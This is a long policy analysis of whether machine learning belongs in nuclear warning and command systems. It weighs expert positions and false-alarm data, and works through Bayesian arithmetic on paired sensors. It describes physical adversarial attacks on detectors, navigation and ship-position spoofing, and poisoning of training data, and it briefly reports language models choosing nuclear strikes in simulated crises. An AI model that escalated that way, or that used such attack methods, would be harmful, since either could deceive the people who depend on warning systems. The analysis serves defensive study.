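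Faster analysis could save at most three minutes before the warning teams report, because in Global Zero's timeline a satellite detects the plume after one minute and the teams report by the fourth. Saving two minutes would add two thirds to a three-minute decision but only a sixth to a twelve-minute one. Software also cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. Infrared satellites should still detect the launch of boost-glide weapons, since rockets launch these too, and the longer delay is in tracking them by radar. Commanders who insist on both kinds of sensor would still have to wait for the radar. Acting without it because the software is fast would gain time but give up their main safeguard against false alarms.

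Modernization gives supporters another reason to adopt AI soon. Many NC3 components began as analogue equipment, and Hays expects the change to digital systems to bring speed and resilience along with new weaknesses. Designing a system for software it will need is usually easier than adding the software decades later. Hays thinks the systems now entering service will probably still be operating when AI far exceeds human abilities. He concludes that planners should start preparing for such a world immediately, which does not necessarily mean installing today's models.

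Supporters also point to rivals' likely use of AI. Hays tells American planners to expect China and Russia to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems. That is a good reason to study how American and rival software might interact, but a weaker reason to copy China and Russia, because a rival's better warning software does not make American warning worse. The United States would be less safe if a rival used AI to forge signals or find submarines, but adding AI to American warning is only one possible response. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are more confident that their forces would survive a first strike and be able to retaliate. On that view, a state that feels vulnerable is under the most pressure to adopt AI early, and a false alarm is also most dangerous in such a state.

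Horowitz points out that tired, angry or poorly trained personnel cost lives in war, and that algorithms might improve on their performance. He also writes that users at first expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for errors. Later, there can be a "trust gap", in which the technology works better than people believe. If nuclear warning is already in a trust gap, delaying adoption forgoes a real benefit. But since overconfidence comes first in Horowitz's account, a state that adopts AI very soon would do so when its operators are most likely to trust the software too much.

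The strongest reply to the detection-first argument is that machine learning may help to detect deception. Agahi writes that advances in AI could improve how a warning system verifies, processes and presents information. Strategic Command has reason to want this. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports a speech in which Correll warned that adversaries could use frontier AI to "generate convincing disinformation at scale" and to support targeting in ways that shorten decision-making. He called for protecting networks and preserving the integrity of data. If catching forged signals requires machine learning, keeping all of it out until detection works could prevent detection from ever working. A state can partly avoid this problem by running the detector alongside the warning chain, where it can flag suspicious inputs but cannot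 change what leaders see. Avin and Amadae accept machine learning for monitoring conventional systems, though not nuclear ones.

### A proposal to automate retaliation

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further than the commanders or the commission. They argued that the United States needs its own "Dead Hand" to deter a nuclear attack on Washington, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount in *Armageddon on Autopilot*.

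The name comes from Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes how it is said to work. Once someone activates the system, a network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear attack. If it finds them, Perimeter waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. Russian officials have said that it still works, but Horowitz notes disagreement about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

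Few current proposals call for an automatic response, but the idea comes from the same concern about time. Leaders who know that retaliation will happen even if they die have less reason to fire early on an uncertain warning. Depp and Scharre acknowledge that the Soviet designers wanted to relieve their leaders of the pressure to fire early. But they argue that such a system makes it easier for an accident to end in nuclear war, and that strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike is a safer answer to new threats. With such forces, nobody has to rely on a sensor to determine that an attack has taken place.

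Schwartz and Horowitz identify another danger, which is that an aggressor could use automation to strengthen its own nuclear threats. They asked British members of parliament and the public to consider a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened a nuclear strike on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more convincing, and were more likely to back down, when it was backed by an automated system. This also gives Lowther and McGiffin some support, because it suggests that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable.

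### What the sceptics deny

Some writers think the alarm about AI and nuclear weapons is misplaced. The AI Frontiers essay opens with a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The essay does not dispute the result but argues that it shows little about real governments, because they will not let a model make that choice.

The essay rejects two premises. The first is that leaders would hand a launch decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. The essay argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to do so, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. It also cites the familiar technical obstacles of manipulated inputs and missing training data. The second premise is that militaries are putting AI into nuclear decisions at all. According to the essay, they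 want it for conventional combat, where they must find and strike thousands of moving targets, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

The argument about leaders is stronger than the one about militaries. Cotton's statement about the "nuclear systems architecture" shows at least an ambition to use AI in nuclear systems, even if Scharre and Depp were right to tell War on the Rocks in June 2026 that such work was getting lower priority. The comparison with fixed targets also concerns nuclear strikes, not warning. A warning centre has to pick out moving objects within minutes, which is much closer to the conventional work that the author says militaries do want AI for.

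The case for learning to detect deception also does not depend on either premise. A leader who would never ask a machine for advice may still look at a picture that software assembled. The essay supports this concern, reporting that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. It also blames AI for intensifying an arms race and for weapons that shorten the time for decisions. It recommends educating leaders about AI, reducing the incentives for arms races and limiting hypersonic weapons, none of which requires putting AI into nuclear warning sooner.

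Horowitz describes a milder scepticism, based on the view that "militaries want their systems to work". Armed forces test equipment strictly and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, but many frightening scenarios assume they would ignore these interests. He adds that the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt the worst predictions, but it does not prove them wrong.

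### Lin's five principles

The case for limited use starts from the variety of jobs that computers do in a nuclear force. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin gives the example of an officer whose word processor completes a word, a use of AI that nobody objects to. The other extreme is letting a computer decide to launch. Lin says no serious proposal for this has emerged, though Lowther and McGiffin came close enough to proposing it that his claim needs qualifying. Lin offers five principles for judging the uses in between, which are the ones that require thought.

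**Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command.** Lin considers promises to keep a human "in the loop" useful but incomplete. He imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human still makes the decision, so the promise is kept, but the leader has only the information the software provides. The promise also leaves unclear whether the "loop" covers the assessment of warning data or only the final decision. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least require governments to say what the human is supposed to do. He adds that decisions about nuclear weapons require wisdom, compassion and mercy, which no computer has yet clearly shown.

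**The risk of AI depends on the rest of a state's nuclear posture**, which includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. A mistaken warning is most dangerous to a state that might launch its missiles before they are destroyed in their silos. If that state had no vulnerable silos, the same software error would matter less. Lin uses silo-based missiles to show that two states could run identical software and face very different risks. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its own.

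**States should not rely on agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces.** Lin considers any such limit unverifiable because satellite photographs, which can reveal a missile silo or a submarine under construction, cannot show what a computer is doing. Even an inspector inside the building would have to examine the running code, and a determined government could disguise that code's purpose.

**A state can reduce the risks of its own AI.** It does not need a rival's consent to do this. Lin considers a use less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

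- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Businesses already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- People can compare the output with a known correct answer.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Safeguards can limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail, does well on most of these conditions. Recommending a course of action in a crisis does badly, because a mistake could be disastrous, there is little time for review, and nobody can look up the right answer. Lin says the conditions measure different things and cannot be combined into a single score, but that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Simply counting them could still mislead, because a use might meet four of the six and remain unacceptable if an error could cause severe harm and there would be no time to catch it.

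None of Lin's six conditions directly covers the risk that an adversary could feed the software false information, which is a serious gap. Someone who favors learning to detect deception before adopting AI could accept Lin's list and add a seventh, that the use has passed tests with forged inputs.

**AI can strengthen human control.** The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons, including their finances, conduct and alcohol use. Software could flag reports that a human reviewer should examine. It could also help confirm the identity of someone seeking access to a weapon, for instance by recognizing the way they walk. These uses support the "never" half of the always/never requirement and do not affect warning of an attack.

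Lin's account of the 1979 false alarm shows why deception belongs on his list. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce. He argues that an AI combining those data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Only someone who looked beyond the data could have discovered the mistake. An adversary able to fake the data from every sensor would create the same problem on purpose. "Almost certainly" may be too strong for software that also checked where its data came from, but that check would be a form of deception detection.

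### Which uses are safe enough

Hays applies similar reasoning in a table that sorts uses by the consequences of failure. Maintenance, equipment monitoring and training simulators are low risk. Software that sets the order in which information reaches a command centre is medium risk, because it could bias decisions by changing how leaders see events. High-risk uses include automated launch, threat assessments by opaque models that shorten human decision-making, and crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time.

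In one high-risk entry, Hays warns that even software for detecting spoofing could cause unintended escalation if connected to an automatic retaliation system. A false report that a rival is forging signals could also start a crisis. Detection software therefore needs the same review as any other learned software in the warning system.

Although Hays lists many benefits of AI, he recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. He cites the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes as a tragedy in which speed left people too little time to deliberate. He wants systems that lose performance gradually when a part fails, explain their results and undergo independent audits. He also wants their designers to show leaders the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, rather than a yes-or-no choice.

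Depp and Scharre are more hopeful about using AI for early warning. They believe well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection and making retaliatory forces more resilient. But they want the Pentagon to settle some practical questions first, including whether an officer may carry an algorithm's recommendation to the president or people must examine the data and form their own judgment. Another is whether operators should see the raw data or only the software's conclusion.

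Depp and Scharre note that software that detects someone fuelling a missile could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". Reporting "fueling" describes what the software has observed and might prompt an analyst to look for more information. But "preparing to launch" is a conclusion about intent, which may be wrong, and a designer who chooses that label has made part of the analyst's judgment years before the crisis.

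They also ask whether the United States should require a "dual algorithm" check, modelled on dual phenomenology. Two AI systems, built differently and trained on different data, would have to agree. This could catch a flaw in one model, but it would not replace a second kind of sensor. If both systems receive the same forged signal, they may make the same mistake and still agree.

Depp and Scharre see answering these questions as a way to speed up adoption, because developers would know what standard they had to meet. Their position is therefore compatible with early adoption for some uses. Unlike less cautious supporters of early adoption, they think the rules have to come before the software. Fail-safe reviews and risk frameworks would serve the same purpose.

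### False confidence from outside the nuclear system

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide, which is a problem for anyone who wants to approve AI one use at a time. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, accepts that machines must not authorize a launch, but thinks agreement on that point has drawn attention away from this subtler danger.

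Much of that information comes from outside NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. Shanahan expects AI to spread through these neighbouring systems whatever governments decide about nuclear command. A small error in one model could pass into others and grow. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were seeing, and in a crisis they might not have time to ask.

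Shanahan considers large language models a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear command suggests. An analyst might use one to summarize reports on an unrelated subject, and the summary might later be used in an assessment that informs nuclear planning but doesn't mention the model. Two assessments that draw on the same faulty summary may seem to confirm each other independently. An invented claim can affect military decisions before anyone checks it, as when the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led American troops to board the ship. Shanahan also worries about AI agents, programs that can take a series of actions on their own, because their behaviour is harder to predict and restrict.

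Lin imagines a crisis caused by AI outside nuclear command. A state gives an AI authority to attack satellites with conventional weapons. The side that loses the satellites could see this as a strategic threat, especially if they also support its nuclear forces. A review limited to NC3 would not examine the software that caused the crisis.

Shanahan proposes studying how the systems affect one another as well as how each performs alone. He wants analysts to map the ways AI could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and to give the results to senior civilian and military leaders. He would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and prohibit some uses if the combined effects proved bad enough. Exercises and war games would help, but he warns that no current simulation captures the whole system in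 a real crisis. He still sees clear value in AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research.

This makes limited use much harder to carry out than Lin's list suggests. A reviewer can examine a maintenance program in isolation, but would have to trace a fused intelligence picture through dozens of tools, some of which change every few months. Disclosure is a more modest requirement, and governments could begin it without settling the wider dispute. It would also help analysts detect deception, because they would know which model to check when a claim seems wrong.

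### Four uses compared

The table applies the three positions to four uses. Some entries combine the views of several writers who do not agree on every detail.

| Use | Adopt soon | Limited use under review | Detection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Yes. | Yes. Lin and Hays treat it as low risk. | Little objection. Dumbacher accepts AI for business processes and simple tasks. |
| Sensor filtering | Yes. It could help people cope with the data and separate launches from debris or sunlight. | Possibly, if people can check the results and the system works without it. Depp and Scharre ask whether two independent algorithms should have to agree. | Not yet. Avin and Amadae exclude machine learning, and Dumbacher would keep confirmation only partly automated. |
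| Data fusion for leaders | Yes. A faster picture could leave more time to decide. | Only with close review. Shanahan wants disclosure and a study of combined effects. | Not until tests with forged inputs show that leaders would be fooled less often than they are now. |
| Suggested responses | Yes as an aid to people, in Hays's list of possible benefits. Lowther and McGiffin would automate retaliation. | Acceptable in peacetime planning, where people can check it. High risk in a fast crisis. | No. Dumbacher and Avin and Amadae would keep it out of nuclear decisions. |

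The two positions barely differ on using AI for maintenance. They differ most on using it for sensor filtering and data fusion, where the case for adoption depends on whether AI would reduce false alarms, whether it would resist deliberate forgeries, and whether its users would notice when it was wrong. Using AI to suggest responses also carries the risk that even accurate advice could do harm by hurrying a leader who had time to wait.

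## Whether machine learning would reduce false alarms

The main argument for allowing machine learning in sensor filtering and data fusion is that leaders would get fewer false alarms. There is little public evidence for this. One learned filter did well in a test on archived satellite data, but nobody has published figures on how it performs in live operations. Its value would also depend on what causes the remaining false alarms, because a better filter does little against a fault or forgery that affects two kinds of sensor at once.

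### What counts as a false alarm

The term "false alarm" covers both tracks on an operator's screen that turn out not to be missiles, which occur thousands of times a month, and warnings serious enough to get generals on the phone, which almost never occur. The best public data series on serious warnings comes from NORAD and covers 1977 to 1983. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reproduces it.

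The series counts the calls that came before any missile attack conference. Duty officers first met in a missile display conference, and more senior people then joined them in a threat assessment conference.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
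| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that officers held routine conferences for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and also when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor. These conferences were therefore not false alarms in the ordinary sense. The third column is a better measure of false alarms. It averages about 143 possible threats a year, of which about one in 167 led to a threat assessment. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

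Possible threats rose almost sixfold over the period. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it doesn't show that the system was getting worse. The series is hard to extend because little has been published about later conferences or their Soviet and Russian equivalents, as Barrett, Baum and Hostetler note in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a study of inadvertent nuclear war.

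Hart and Goldwater give the causes of four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980. A radar misread a falling rocket body, the 1979 training tape fed simulated data into NORAD's computer, Soviet submarines launched real missiles in training, and a computer chip failed. None of the four involved a satellite mistaking sunlight or a fire for a missile, so software that was only better at telling missiles from other sources of heat would not have prevented them. Four cases involving 1970s computers cannot settle what would happen now, but they show that the most common false signals are not necessarily the ones that reach senior officers.

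### What machine learning has been shown to do

The only measured result comes from False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software that Northrop Grumman has been developing for the US Space Force. According to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies about five real events a month.

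Engineers trained the software on archived real and false tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the current generation of American warning satellites. It assesses dozens of features of each new track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and estimates whether the track is real. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real events. If false tracks kept appearing at the current rate, operators would still see about 240 for every real one after that cut.

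The claim that the software discarded no real events matters more, but it is hard to judge because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the study. If the usual ratio applied, there were only about 83. Keeping all 83 would give 95 percent confidence that the software misses fewer than about 3.5 percent of real events, which is a weak guarantee for nuclear warning. The developers may have included many more real tracks, which would make the evidence stronger. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives the reduction in false tracks as 70 percent. Neither account explains why the figures differ or states whether the software was tested on tracks it had not trained on.

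Accounts also differ on what would happen to a doubtful track. Sodders says the aim is to show operators fewer false events. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in 2024 that the software would still show an operator a track it rated as unlikely, so that a person could decide. Showing these tracks would let operators catch the software's mistakes, but it would save them less work than filtering the tracks out.

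The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim also reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start that year. It is less clear whether that happened. In September 2025 a warning squadron accepted new data-processing software for the FORGE ground system. Space Operations Command said the new software would be faster and more accurate, but gave no figures and did not mention the false-track filter. In 2026 Agahi was still writing about what the filter could do "if successful".

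Agahi describes two other uses whose benefits are still unproven. One is to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which warning satellites were already doing in the 1970s. Machine learning might make the comparison more accurate, but Agahi cites no measured improvement.

Machine learning could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a faulty instrument. Equipment faults are a real cause of false warnings. NORAD officials told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. But the chip that failed in 1980 was in equipment that prepared messages for other command posts, so software that monitored only the sensors would have missed it. NORAD's remedies included a program to check outgoing messages against the original data and a display of what it was sending,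 neither of which needed machine learning.

Data fusion is at an even earlier stage. Military Times reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants bidders to demonstrate significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. Nobody has publicly met that requirement yet. It would also be useful to compare new systems with trained crews, because a system could outperform old software and still do worse than the people who use it. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a military public-affairs article, claims that one operator beat an automated warning task every time, but this is weak evidence because the article doesn't specify the task.

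### Training without an attack

Dumbacher's objection that no data exist on nuclear attacks applies less to this filter than to software that would judge whether an attack is under way, because the filter has to separate missiles from everything else, and missile tests provide real examples. But the Soviet training launches of 1980 involved real missiles, so even a perfect filter would have passed them to the operators. Deciding that they were not an attack required knowing where the missiles were going and what the Soviet Union was doing, which Agahi calls the political and military context.

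Even for missiles, the archive has gaps. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that engineers may need to fill them with simulated data. For a new or rarely tested missile, they could model how its rocket fuel burns and calculate the heat a satellite would detect. Warning system failures are also rare, so engineers would have to simulate many of those too.

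Simulated data contain only what their designers thought of. If engineers train and test the software on data from the same simulator, a high score shows that the software has learned the simulator, which may not resemble a war. In 2021, Hruby and Miller considered methods for testing and validating AI to be at a very early stage.

A crisis is likely to produce situations outside the training data, where learned software is most likely to fail. Most of the archive comes from peacetime, when missiles usually fly singly or in small groups. In a large attack, many objects would travel close together, and Marsh notes that four or five missiles can sometimes look like 30, especially amid debris. The Pentagon says its existing tools still struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects. But a large attack can be easier to recognize as real, because a mass launch is strong evidence of one. Marsh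 expects more difficulty with a single apparent missile, which might be a natural phenomenon or a fault.

Stengel told C4ISRNET that engineers would have to add new or modified weapons to the training data as countries introduced them. Engineers cannot do this for a weapon that an adversary hides until a war. Commanders may also move or reconfigure sensors during a crisis, and Hart and Goldwater say such changes could produce unusual data even in routine operations.

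The sensors are changing in peacetime as well. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares a new warning architecture. FORGE is supposed to handle data from new satellites in several orbits, but Northrop Grumman trained its filter on SBIRS archives. Stengel expects more sensitive sensors to produce more false tracks. A good filter would then be more useful, but the SBIRS archives would be less representative of the data the filter has to process.

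### One alarm, two alarms and a shared cause

Even an accurate sensor gives mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is extremely rare. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats warning as this kind of problem. Analysts start with an estimate of the probability that an attack is happening and revise it as imperfect signals arrive.

A worked example shows how much the starting belief matters. All the numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates of any real system:

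- The chance of an attack in one observation window is one in a million (assumed).
- Each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks (assumed).
- Each sensor gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of windows without an attack (assumed).

In a billion windows there would be 1,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 990 of them but also give about a million false alarms. After a single alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is therefore about 0.1 percent.

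The second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's, which is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm by coincidence in about 1,000 windows. When both give an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 49 percent.

Now suppose there is also a one-in-100,000 chance per window (assumed) that a shared fault or deception triggers both sensors. That adds 10,000 false double alarms to the billion windows. Only 980 of roughly 12,000 double alarms are now real, so the chance of attack after two alarms falls to about 8 percent. In general, where *p* is the chance of attack, *d* each sensor's detection rate, *f* its false-alarm rate and *s* the chance of a shared cause, the result is very nearly:

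P(attack given two alarms) = *pd*² / (*pd*² + *f*² + *s*)

A state could improve this system in two ways. It could use a better classifier to reduce the false alarms that each sensor produces on its own, or it could catch more of the shared causes that trigger false alarms in both sensors. The table shows the chance that two alarms indicate a real attack, under two assumptions about how common shared causes are.

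| Improvement (all assumed) | Shared cause: 1 in 100,000 windows (assumed) | Shared cause: 1 in 100 million windows (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 49% |
| Each sensor gives a tenth as many false alarms | 9% | 98% |
| The state catches 90% of shared faults and deceptions | 33% | 49% |
| Both | 49% | 99% |

If shared causes are common, the better classifier barely helps, because it cuts the coincidences from 1,000 to 10 but leaves all 10,000 shared false alarms. If shared causes are very rare, nearly all false double alarms are coincidences, and the classifier makes two alarms close to conclusive. The two improvements are equally useful when a shared cause occurs about once in 900,000 windows, roughly as often as a coincidence.

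Northrop Grumman's filter would do less than the classifier in the table, because it applies only to satellite data and its reported reduction is only fivefold. If all of that reduction carried over to serious false alarms, which is a generous assumption, the chance of attack after two alarms would rise from 8.2 to 8.8 percent in the first column and from 49 to 82 percent in the second. The filter may mostly remove tracks that operators would have dismissed anyway, in which case its main benefit would be to reduce their workload.

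Marsh's thesis shows how strongly such results depend on false alarms being independent. She assumed one false alarm a year across the radars and satellites together, and calculated that about once in 19,000 years a second, unrelated one would follow within 27 minutes, soon enough for the two to overlap for the time needed to carry out a launch. But if we assume that one in a thousand of those yearly false alarms came from a cause that also triggered the other kind of sensor, the figure would become about once in 950 years.

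Other researchers have built fuller models. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) combines random false alarms with fault trees, which map the sequences of failures that could lead to war. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's signals as independent or correlated. Software that merges radar and satellite data could correlate their signals, making two alarms together weaker evidence of an attack even if each sensor became more accurate.

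The historical record is too short to show which column of the table is closer to the truth. If we assume a window lasts an hour, a shared cause that fools both kinds of sensor in one window in 100,000 would occur about every 11 years, and one that does so in one window in 100 million would occur about every 11,000 years. NORAD's seven-year series covers about 61,000 hours, so even if no such cause occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as one window in 20,000.

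Past accidents are also a poor guide to deliberate deception, which depends on what an adversary wants and can do. An adversary might attempt it only in a crisis, when a real attack is also more likely. Suppose the chance of attack in the first column rose a hundredfold and nothing else changed. The chance of attack after two alarms would then be 90 percent, but it would be 9 percent if the chance of a shared deception also rose a hundredfold. Supporters of early adoption and supporters of learning to detect deception first could therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what to buy, because they differ on how likely deception is.

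### When software rejects a real attack

The percentages in the table leave out attacks that the system misses. Suppose the tool that catches 90 percent of shared deceptions also wrongly rejects 5 percent of real attacks. The chance of attack after two accepted alarms falls only from 33 to 32 percent. But the share of real attacks that produce two accepted alarms drops from 98 to 93 percent, so the system misses more than three times as many attacks.

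A rejected alarm would also still deserve attention. In this example, a double alarm that the tool rejects has about a 0.5 percent chance of being a real attack, roughly five times the chance after a single ordinary alarm. Labeling such an alarm as suspicious would be safer than removing it from the screen.

Better software can reduce both false alarms and missed launches. The Space Force's study suggests that it may have done so for false tracks, but only a test with many real launches could confirm this. Marsh writes that one kind of error cannot fall without the other rising, which is true if officers only change how readily the same sensor raises an alarm.

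Fewer false alarms can also make people better at recognizing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the crews who handled the false data of 1980 well could have coped if a real attack had followed. An adversary could create that confusion deliberately, and War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that operators fooled by contrived false alarms will be reluctant to declare an emergency. If engineers added those alarms to a training archive as ordinary false tracks, the software could also become less likely to report a real attack.

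How much a missed attack matters depends on how the state plans to respond to a warning. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compare policies that range from launching on an assessment of the attack to launching only after impact, and the choice among them depends partly on how reliable the warning is. A state that relies on launching vulnerable silo-based missiles before they are destroyed has the most to lose both from a filter that hides a real missile and from one that lets a convincing forgery through.

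## Whether forged sensor data can be detected

How well a defender can detect a forgery depends mostly on where it enters the warning system, because attacks at different points require different kinds of access and leave different traces. An adversary can change the scene a sensor observes, imitate the signal it receives, alter data on the way to a command centre, or tamper with the model that interprets the data.

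| Where the false picture enters | Example | What an attacker would need | What a defender can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | A decoy, or a surface pattern that confuses a detector | Control of the object or place under observation, and often knowledge of the model | Other kinds of sensor, other viewing angles, behaviour over time |
| Signal | A false navigation signal or radar echo | A transmitter within range and knowledge of the signal's format | Authentication codes, the signal's direction and strength, independent clocks and positions |
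| Data link or software | Altered or simulated data inside the network | A way into the network, through a supplier, an insider or a software flaw | The original records at the sensor site, message codes, the integrity of the software |
| Model | Poisoned training data | A way to place material in the training data | Where the data came from, and how the model behaves in hostile tests |

### Decoys and adversarial examples

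A decoy such as a dummy tank can deceive people as well as software, but an adversarial example may deceive only the software, because it exploits the way a trained model calculates its answer.

An image classifier computes a score from thousands of pixel values. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, so many small changes in the right direction add up. Suppose a model uses 10,000 pixels, with weights that average 0.01 in size. If an attacker shifts every pixel in the right direction by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. That may be enough to reverse the classification, although a person would barely notice the difference. Small changes can also accumulate in real networks, which are more complicated. If a model uses a few dozen features of a missile track, as Northrop Grumman's filter does, an attacker has fewer values to shift, though each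 one probably matters more.

An attacker needs the model's internal details to calculate the best changes. Researchers call an attack that uses these details a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker only observes the model's outputs or practises on a similar model. Keeping a military model secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

A defender who tests a detector only against simulated attacks can prepare for the wrong attack. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used full knowledge of a detector to design printed patterns meant to stop it from noticing a car in overhead images. In simulation, patterns placed around the car worked best and cut the detector's confidence by about 86 percent on average. In real photographs, a pattern on the car's roof worked better and cut confidence by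 roughly 66 to 80 percent.

Attacks on infrared cameras have worked well at short range. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put cold patches on people's clothing and reported a 92.59 percent success rate in hiding the wearers from pedestrian detectors in physical trials. The attack required no inside knowledge of the detectors, and one design worked for different people and poses. But an attacker cannot reproduce the fine patterns that work in visible light, because heat spreads through materials and infrared cameras record coarse images with a single channel of intensity.

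The evidence on radar is weaker. Most of it concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. In a simulation in *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), four reflectors near a vehicle fooled a recognition model 69.1 percent of the time when the attacker knew the model but not the radar's viewing angle. The paper says nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) says earlier work neglected physical constraints. It offers a method closer to electronic jamming and claims only that the method has strong potential for physical use.

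According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), SAR images contain so little information that an effective attack has to make stronger and more noticeable changes. That should help a defender if someone notices the changes, but Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find SAR images hard to read and so tend to rely on algorithms. Human review is a better safeguard for ordinary photographs. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, imagine an attack that makes recognition software mistake an airliner for a military target, but think the image would be unlikely to fool the human eye.

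None of these experiments involved a missile-warning sensor. A pedestrian detector detects people at close range, while a warning satellite detects rocket plumes from far out in space. Warning radars track objects in flight and do not photograph the ground. The attacks on cars and pedestrians also aim to hide real objects, whereas an adversary who wanted to start a war by deception would need to make the system report a launch that had not happened. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) notes that infrared researchers have used inconsistent tests, so comparing the success rates is risky too. The studies establish that learned detectors have this weakness across several kinds of imagery, but not how often an attack on a government's own sensors would succeed.

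### Forged positions and signals

Forged signals are already routine outside the laboratory. The best-documented cases involve satellite navigation. A receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, which a stronger imitation can drown out (spoofing). OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other people who run international flights, reported in 2024 that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day that January and about 1,500 a day by August. False positions can also set off a cockpit's terrain alarm, which relies on the same navigation data, so one forged signal can produce two errors that seem to support each other.

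Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System, but a standard message does not prove who sent it. In June 2021, during a tense period, USNI News reported that tracking data showed two NATO warships, one British and one Dutch, sailing from Odesa to the approaches of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. The data had been forged, and live webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa.

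Civilian signals are easier to forge than military ones because their formats are public and many carry no authentication. Military receivers can use encrypted navigation signals. An infrared warning satellite does not rely on a missile to report its own position, so a false position report cannot deceive it. To create a false radar echo, an attacker would need a transmitter in a suitable place and detailed knowledge of the radar.

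False position data for civilian ships and aircraft could still reach people who deal with nuclear warning, because NORAD's Pathfinder takes in commercial data. A forged track could make an ambiguous warning look like part of a larger attack. People would be most likely to catch the forgery if they could check the position against a source the forger did not control.

### Data links and software

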